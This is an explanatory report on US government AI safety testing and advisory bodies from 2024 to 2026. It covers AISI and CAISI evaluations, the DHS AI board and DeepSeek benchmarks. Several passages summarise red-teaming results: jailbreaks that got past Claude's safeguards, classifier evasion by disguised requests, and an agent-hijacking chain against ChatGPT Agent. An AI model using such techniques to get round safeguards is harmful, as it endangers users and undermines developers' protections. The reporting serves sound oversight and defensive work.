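In biology, AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, with a human baseline set by PhD-level experts. For AI development, it tested models on improving the quality or speed of other machine learning systems, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. The UK institute added software engineering and general reasoning tasks.

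The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June 2024 version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

### What they found

The table gives the main scores, with the best result from any comparison model beside each.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
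| Non-expert hacking (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning systems (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges, and its best rival solved 14. The UK institute used only 14 apprentice challenges in the first round, so the difference between 36% and 29% is one challenge, with five solved instead of four.

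The clearest advance was on the public challenges, where o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error on each score was about eight percentage points, so the totals alone are weak evidence of an improvement. But NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, which is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, no model in either round solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

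UK staff also intervened manually to see how much help Sonnet needed. One challenge required the model to exploit three weaknesses in a system. Sonnet consistently identified two, but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. On an easier challenge, it failed to write a working attack even after the testers gave it the right strategy and some of the code.

Sonnet's scores show how much the results depended on the set-up. It scored 36% on the apprentice challenges in the first round and 46% in the second, when it was a comparison model. On improving machine learning systems, its score fell from 57% to at most 49% after AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each. The first round used a pre-release version, which may explain some of the difference. The second technical report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also gives two apprentice scores for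 o1, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's summary gives 36%.

In biology, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences once AISI gave it suitable software. It matched them at reading tables and scored well below them on the other three sets of questions. With similar software, o1 approached the experts on sequences. AISI also rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions so that models had to produce their own answers. Scores generally fell, so some of the earlier success had come from picking among options. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models.

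The most worrying result was that most of the publicly known jailbreak prompts AISI tried got past Sonnet's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. The UK institute also routinely got past them, using a mix of public and private methods. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that these results matched earlier research on other systems, and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. The evaluation of o1 did not cover safeguards, and the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

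### Time and caveats

Both institutes' technical reports say only that testing took place over "a limited period", without giving the number of days. They warn that users with more time would probably get better performance out of the models. The testers also spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

Comparisons between companies were even less reliable. In the first round, the testers had tuned their agent software mainly for Anthropic's models. In the second round, the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers built workarounds. They made no claims about how other versions of o1 would perform.

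Both reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered a few subjects with methods that were still changing. None of the hacking challenges were at the level of a state attacker, and the biology questions dealt with ordinary research, not weapons.

The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, nonetheless found the Sonnet results alarming. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* stressed the weak safeguards and the model's ability to match human experts in biology. The point about safeguards is well supported, but the comparison with experts overstates the evidence. Sonnet beat the experts on only one of five sets of multiple-choice questions, and AISI wanted laboratory studies before drawing conclusions about how much the model would help in practice.

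### Objections to the institute

The Center for AI Policy had already criticized the institute's budget in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), which found that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore, although it invested more in AI than any other country with such a body. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* compares £100 million for the UK institute with $10 million for the American one. This exaggerates the difference, because the British money was secured until 2030 and the American sum covered 2024/25. The Center for AI Policy conceded that US funding was "middling at best" on an annual basis. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's office called the $10 million a "down payment". TRAINS also partly made up for the limited funding. Experts from the NSA and CISA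 helped AISI with its hacking tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

AISI's dependence on the companies was harder to fix. All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments had promised to test their models, but by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI access. Kelly had replied in July that the leading companies' commitments would make testing possible, and for these two she was right. In December she gave a reason for caution about stricter measures. Reuters' *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (2024) reported her saying that officials had no easy fix to recommend because developers themselves were still working out how to prevent abuse. The jailbreak results support her on that, but they do not justify letting a company refuse a test, since a government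 can require access to a model without knowing how to make it safe.

The schedule left little time to act on a bad result. The developers got the findings before release, but the public got them four weeks after Sonnet's launch and thirteen days after o1's. OpenAI mentioned the evaluation in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. NIST's summaries mention no changes that either company made in response, though AISI may have suggested some privately. The institutes said they planned longer tests of Sonnet after its release, which their agreements allowed. Such tests could inform the next model or a later fix, but they could not prevent the release of a dangerous model.

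Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not by itself cancel the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly left on 5 February, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. The Commerce Department renamed the institute that June.

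## The Homeland Security board and other advisory committees, 2024 to 2026

While AISI was hiring its first testers, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was setting up the advisory board that Biden's order required. The board lasted less than eleven months and dealt with companies' use of AI to run critical infrastructure such as power grids, whereas AISI examined models before their release.

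### The board and its members

DHS announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. According to the founding notice (DHS, 2024), the board would advise the secretary of homeland security on the security and resilience of critical infrastructure that uses AI. The department's press release, reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), listed two initial tasks: recommending ways to adopt AI safely in essential services, and providing a forum for the department, infrastructure operators and AI companies to share information about security risks.

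The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chaired the board himself, according to Thropp (2024). He told reporters that its advice would cover all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, as reported in The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. Federal News Network published the full list of 22 members, who fall into five groups:

- **AI developers (6):** the chief executives of Adobe, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI
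- **Chip, cloud and network companies (4):** the chief executives of AMD, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Nvidia
- **Infrastructure and defence companies (3):** the chief executives of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman
- **Civil society and universities (6):** Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights
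- **Officials (3):** Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, Mayor Bruce Harrell of Seattle and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser

Eight of these companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Infrastructure operators were much less well represented. None of the business members ran an electricity grid, a water system, a bank or a hospital, though Seattle, where board member Bruce Harrell was mayor, owns its power and water utilities.

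The objection that attracted attention at the time was that the board lacked representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, saw "a large conflict of interest" in choosing companies that keep their models closed. He argued in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that such companies have a financial incentive to advise against open models and cite safety as the reason.

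Shepardson reported in *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* that Mayorkas said "it was very important to bring key developers" onto the board, citing their experience and their power over how AI develops. That explains why OpenAI and Anthropic had seats, but not why Meta did not, since its Llama models were then the best-known open models from an American company. Thacker's complaint was a little too broad, because IBM, which had a seat, had founded an alliance for open AI with Meta a few months earlier. He could not count on FACA's balanced-membership rule for an appeal, because the board was created under section 871, which lets the secretary set that rule aside.

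According to the press release, the board would first meet in early May and then every quarter, which would have allowed about three meetings before the change of administration. The secretary could also set aside FACA's openness rules, so the public had no guarantee of seeing minutes. The best evidence of the board's work is therefore the document it produced.

### The framework of November 2024

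On 14 November 2024 DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which it wrote in consultation with the board. The board had concluded that everyone in the AI supply chain needed clear guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The framework considers the dangers of attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. It makes recommendations to five groups.

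| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software, control access, protect data centres, watch for unusual activity and give customers a way to report it |
| AI developers | Build security in from the start, test for dangerous abilities, bias and likely failures, protect privacy, and support independent assessment of higher-risk models |
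| Infrastructure owners and operators | Account for AI in their cybersecurity, protect customers' data when adapting a model, tell the public how they use AI, monitor results and share them with developers |
| Civil society, including universities | Help to write standards, study how to evaluate AI in infrastructure, and inform the values and safeguards behind it |
| Governments | Use AI responsibly in public services, and advance safety through laws, regulation and work with other countries |

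The framework's recommendations are all voluntary. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the framework more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance because it gives each group its own recommendations. Alston & Bird noted that DHS meant it to complement the White House commitments, which did not cover companies that buy AI.

Suppose Lakeside, a fictional electricity company, wants to buy a tool from Northfield, a fictional developer. The tool reads data from sensors on the grid and drafts switching instructions, which control-room staff use to route power around a fault. The tool runs on a third company's cloud.

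The cloud company would secure the servers and tell both customers how to report anything suspicious. Northfield would test the model for dangerous abilities and ways it could fail. A wrong instruction could black out a town, so Northfield should probably also let an independent assessor examine the model. Lakeside would include the tool in its security planning, perhaps by letting the tool draft instructions but not operate a switch. It would also protect any customer records it used to adapt the model, and tell customers where it used AI.

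The recommendations still apply after the sale. If the tool proposed sending power through an ice-covered line during the first winter storm, Lakeside would record the mistake and report it to Northfield. Researchers could then use the record to design a better test, and a state regulator could decide whether all utilities needed a rule.

But Northfield could refuse to show Lakeside its test results, and Lakeside could do little except buy from someone else. The framework is useful to Lakeside as a list of things to ask for. If Lakeside had enough bargaining power, it could make the recommendations binding by getting Northfield to sign a purchase contract that included them. A small utility buying from one of the largest technology companies often would not have that power.

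Public evidence that operators adopted the framework is weak. WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) passed it on to water utilities within a week, which shows only that they could have read it. IBM's *DHS* quotes the company's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, calling the framework "a powerful tool", but he sat on the board that helped to produce it. The framework has no procedure for signing up or reporting progress, so operators could have followed or ignored every recommendation without anyone outside knowing.

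The framework also had very little time to catch on. DHS intended it as a "living document", to be revised as AI changed. Eight days after publication, *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure* (Silva, 2024) reported concerns that it might change. Within ten weeks of publication, the board had no members left to revise it.

### The closures of early 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamin Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. He cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and the need to prioritize national security in his memo, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

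Most of the criticism concerned a different body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major hacking incidents. It was examining how Salt Typhoon, a group backed by China, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused the president of trying to "stack" that board with loyalists. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said replacing members was fairly standard for a new administration, though she regretted anything that made the investigation slower or less thorough.

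In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of one of the department's science committees was more critical, predicting that the new committees would tell officials what they wanted to hear. He had served under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and recalled a colleague who listed his politics as "liberal Democrat" on a form during that time and kept his place. New administrations do often replace advisers, as Fixler says, but that leaves the committee in existence, and DHS soon went further.

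On 19 February Trump signed an order on reducing the federal bureaucracy, which gave three White House advisers 30 days to name more advisory committees that he should end as unnecessary. DHS acted before the 30 days were up. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended eight bodies, effective 7 March, including the AI board and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The only reason it gave was that ending them was "in the best interest of the Department of Homeland Security". It did not criticize the AI board's advice or members, or withdraw the framework.

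### The partnership council and its replacement

The loss of the partnership council caused much more alarm than the loss of the AI board. DHS created the council in 2006, and infrastructure companies used it for nearly two decades to exchange sensitive information with the government. In each sector, companies formed one council and government agencies formed another, and the two met to agree on priorities and recommendations. They could meet privately because the arrangement was exempt from FACA, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains. For example, a water company could tell the FBI about a weakness in its pumps without disclosing it publicly.

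The closure "frustrated and alarmed" operators, according to Smart Cities Dive. Andrew Garbarino, the leading Republican on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, also planned to raise his concerns with DHS, according to Malware News' *Top House cyber lawmaker to press DHS on key infrastructure group’s shutdown*. CISA, the part of DHS that worked with the council, tried to keep some form of coordination going, according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. CyberMaterial reported that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed their own group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, to work on shared cybersecurity risks.

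DHS confirmed in January 2026 that it was working on a replacement, according to FDD (2026). The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), followed around 1 July, nearly sixteen months after the closure. Its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the secretary through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reported that CISA promised private discussions and said it had learned from the old council.

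DHS presented ANCHOR-CI as the successor to the partnership council. It covers threats to infrastructure in general and did not bring back the AI board, although AI companies might find a place on an industry council. Lakeside now has a place to discuss an attack on its grid with federal officials, but it has no dedicated forum for telling Northfield's chief executive, with the secretary present, that AI suppliers will not share their test results.

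### The National AI Advisory Committee

Two other bodies advise the White House. Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so no secretary can abolish it by issuing a notice. The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto, although FedScoop credits him with signing it.

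The law requires the secretary of commerce to set up the committee and choose members with varied experience from universities, companies, nonprofits and civil society, according to PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. NIST runs the committee. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice-chair. Other members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, so developers had seats but did not dominate the committee.

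NAIAC's first annual report offered the White House 14 objectives and 24 actions, according to NAIAC (2024), and the committee had held 22 meetings by September 2024. It published its work and put videos of its public meetings online, so outsiders could follow its reasoning, which they could not do with the DHS board. The documents listed by NIST (2025) cover topics ranging from government purchasing to science and civil rights. One from October 2023 recommends "institutional structures to support safer AI systems". Harris announced AISI the following month, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the committee played any part in it.

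On 28 January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, the committee approved a draft report with ten priorities for him, MeriTalk reported. The report presented its proposals as ways to reach the administration's own goals on American leadership and competitiveness. By July, NIST's page for the committee showed no scheduled meetings. The law that created the committee was still in force in April 2026, and that January a House subcommittee held a hearing to help it prepare a renewal of the act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The law protects the committee from abolition but does not require a president to consult it, and the committee appears to be dormant.

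### The president's science council

Trump set up his own version of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology by executive order in January 2025. It could have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). He took fourteen months to appoint the first 13 members.

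Seven of the members lead or helped to found large technology companies, by R&D World's count: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam invest in technology. John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, is the only academic. The other three are David Friedberg, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

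Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) cites Scientific American's observation that 12 of the 13 are executives. The choice of companies matters more for AI safety. Google and Meta develop frontier models, and Nvidia and AMD sell the chips those models run on, so several members would gain or lose money from any limits the council recommended. Huang and Su had also sat on the DHS board, but that board included six members from civil society and universities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a seat on the council, and Fortune (2026) noted the absence of Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

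At first the White House wanted the council to concentrate on what new technologies would mean for American workers. It received a safety assignment on 15 October 2026, when the White House's new task force on AI commissioned a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and uses of AI that could be either civilian or military;
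- "model control and accountability".

The task force had only 120 days to complete its work, and the council had still never met. The council's first meeting was due on Friday 6 November, and the announcement said that members would advise the task force. The administration cancelled the meeting (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The Energy Department's website briefly showed 13 November as the new date before the department withdrew it by email. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before the planned meeting, but the White House gave no reason for the cancellation, according to *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

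As of early November 2026, the council had received a request for advice on AI safety but had published none. Its members may well advise the president in private, since many have easy access to him. Private advice leaves no minutes for anyone to check, although FACA exists partly to require them.

### What advice can add to testing

In AISI's testing, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges. More testing could make that figure more precise but could not determine whether it was too high for release. That depends on how well utilities can defend themselves, how much the model helps defenders, and how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. A committee that includes developers, utility managers, and consumer advocates can debate those questions and advise an official.

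Committees can also look at what happens after a sale. AISI could have tested Northfield's model thoroughly and still missed Lakeside's problem with icy lines, because the fault appears only when the model is connected to that grid in winter. The DHS framework recommended that operators report such failures to developers. Neither of AISI's August 2024 agreements included an operator.

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the best example of what a committee can find out about a company. In early 2024 it reported on the theft of tens of thousands of State Department emails from Microsoft's systems. It blamed a company culture that put sales and speed to market ahead of security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Testing Microsoft's products could not have revealed this. But the review board's job was to investigate past incidents, whereas the AI board, whose members included Microsoft's chief executive,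 was there to advise.

An advisory committee's influence also depends on the official who receives its advice. The former DHS adviser worked under several undersecretaries for science and technology, and said some valued the committee's recommendations and others did not. He also remembered a meeting at which members liked a proposal until he asked whether it was unconstitutional. A colleague with a law degree confirmed that it was, and they dropped it. The adviser saw this as the system working.

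## The renamed testing centre and its agreements with five developers, 2025 to mid-2026

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although AISI had never had the power to limit anyone.

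CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued much of AISI's work. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected it to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks and act as the industry's main contact in government, all of which AISI had done under Biden.

The range of risks narrowed. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also required AISI to test models' ability to act autonomously, which Lutnick did not mention. He gave far more attention to foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign models, and look for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider control or spy on a system. It would also help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.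 That is an odd task for a measurement body, since foreign officials may trust its test results less if it is also lobbying them.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

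### The AI Action Plan

The White House gave CAISI a longer list of tasks on 23 July 2025, in a policy document reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan justifies testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its best models probably indicate what adversaries will soon have. CAISI was to lead these tests in partnership with the developers. It was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, especially those used in American infrastructure, and to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

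Other tasks were closer to AISI's original concerns. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military research, would work with CAISI to understand why models produce the outputs they do, keep models under control, and make them harder to trick. The plan describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood" and says this makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. CAISI would also help other agencies run their own evaluations, hold meetings on testing at least twice a year, and contribute to standards for high-security data centres and to plans for responding to AI failures.

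These were all recommended actions, and many named several agencies, so the list is a better guide to what the administration wanted from CAISI than to what CAISI had the staff to do. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

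On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. Unlike NIST's summaries of the 2024 evaluations, both accounts described specific flaws and what the company had done about them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses software on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

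The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an agent into following malicious instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. They reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

The case is a good argument for a government team with mixed skills, because a conventional security specialist might have dismissed the two flaws and someone who studied only the model's answers might never have found them. Although CAISI had early access, OpenAI's account suggests that it worked out the attack when the product was already in use, so customers were exposed until the fix.

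Anthropic gave the two governments access to its classifiers, which are filters that check for attempts to get harmful help from a model. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers examined several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. They received versions of the models with full, partial and no protection, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt.

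The testers got past the filters mainly by disguising harmful requests or adding misleading context. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. One attack worked for nearly any kind of request, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

Anthropic did not separate CAISI's findings from those of the UK institute, so it is hard to know how much CAISI contributed. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that CAISI found the flaws in the agent, while the UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

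Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and neither lists any flaws left unfixed. CAISI published no technical report on this work, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts. Still, a one-day fix and a redesign are specific claims, and the companies had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products. Both companies concluded that testers find more through long cooperation than in a single test before launch. Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with the testers at critical times.

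### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. Its first large report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers tried a well-known jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of plainly harmful requests, while the American models did so for only 8%. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

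The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows CAISI's methods in more detail. V4 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission. It ran the model on rented American chips. Staff used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's published scores to make sure that a set-up error was not lowering the model's scores. They chose all the benchmarks before seeing any results. The main scores, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

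| Subject and benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software: PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
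| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall ability scores with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the whole pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then

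p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every extra 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points higher, would succeed about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5, which is 460 points higher, would succeed about 93% of the time.

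On this scale, V4 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore put V4 eight months behind the American frontier, but called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

In DeepSeek's own technical report, however, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on benchmarks that the company selected. The choice of benchmarks helps to explain the difference. In the table, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but lost badly on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

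A good argument for CAISI's choice of tests is that the questions in PortBench and in the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used are not public, so a developer cannot train a model on the answers, by accident or otherwise. This makes high scores on them stronger evidence of ability than high scores on older public tests. But because CAISI built PortBench and kept it private, DeepSeek could not have reported a score on it, and outsiders cannot check whether it is fair.

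The size of the gap also depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, however many benchmarks it contained. A plain average of the nine scores puts V4 about 14 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. Averaging within each subject first widens the gap to 20 points, because V4's two worst subjects, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one benchmark each in the table. CAISI did not use simple averages, and its ability scale draws on a larger pool of benchmarks and models, so this is only a rough check. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. V4 was clearly behind on hard new tasks, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as "eight months".

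The cost results suggest that CAISI does not publish only what pleases the secretary. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in the V4 report it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI also evaluated models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes Moonshot's November 2025 model as China's best at that time. In hacking, Chinese models may lag by less than eight months. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. This finding is useful to the operators of power stations and hospitals,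 because nobody can recall an open-weight model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had prioritised rapid innovation without guardrails.

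NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That total appears to include tests done after release, so it is not a count of models examined before release.

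Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If Northfield, the fictional developer, signed on these terms, it might supply its new model in two copies, one without safeguards and one with the normal safeguards. Testers could use the unprotected copy to measure the most the model can do for an attacker, because it would not refuse their requests, and the normal copy to find out how hard it is to get past the refusals. If they tested only the normal copy, a dangerous model could look weak, and its safeguards might fail a week after release.

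The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and staff from across the government may take part. AISI's assignment in 2024 had covered only unclassified tests. In a classified setting, testers can use attack methods known only to intelligence agencies and discuss what foreign hackers are trying to do. But they may be unable to tell the public, or even all of the developer's staff, what they found.

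NIST describes the companies' improvements to their products as voluntary. Its announcement does not include the agreements or mention any power to delay a release, minimum testing period or duty to publish results. Northfield would still have to ask how long before launch it must hand over the model.

Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had all signed the White House commitments in 2023 but were not part of the May announcement. Meta's absence was the most obvious, and TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* pointed it out. NIST's list of the centre's work, as of early December 2026, shows no later testing agreement with any of the three. But the list also omits the May agreements, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a company has not signed.

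Within a week of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed its page about the May agreements. On 11 May visitors to the page found an error message, and later a redirect to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). TNW reported that this website had general information about the testing programme but not the details from the deleted page. The department did not explain the removal, and neither it nor the companies announced that the testing had stopped.

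### Security work and wider safety questions

Considerable evidence up to mid-2026 supports the view that CAISI became a more useful security body than AISI had been. It worked with more developers, helped fix at least one serious flaw in a popular product, and tested foreign models that American businesses were already using. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI for that purpose, because no state could match federal expertise. OpenAI also wants a single national system of safety rules, so its support for CAISI is partly self-interested.

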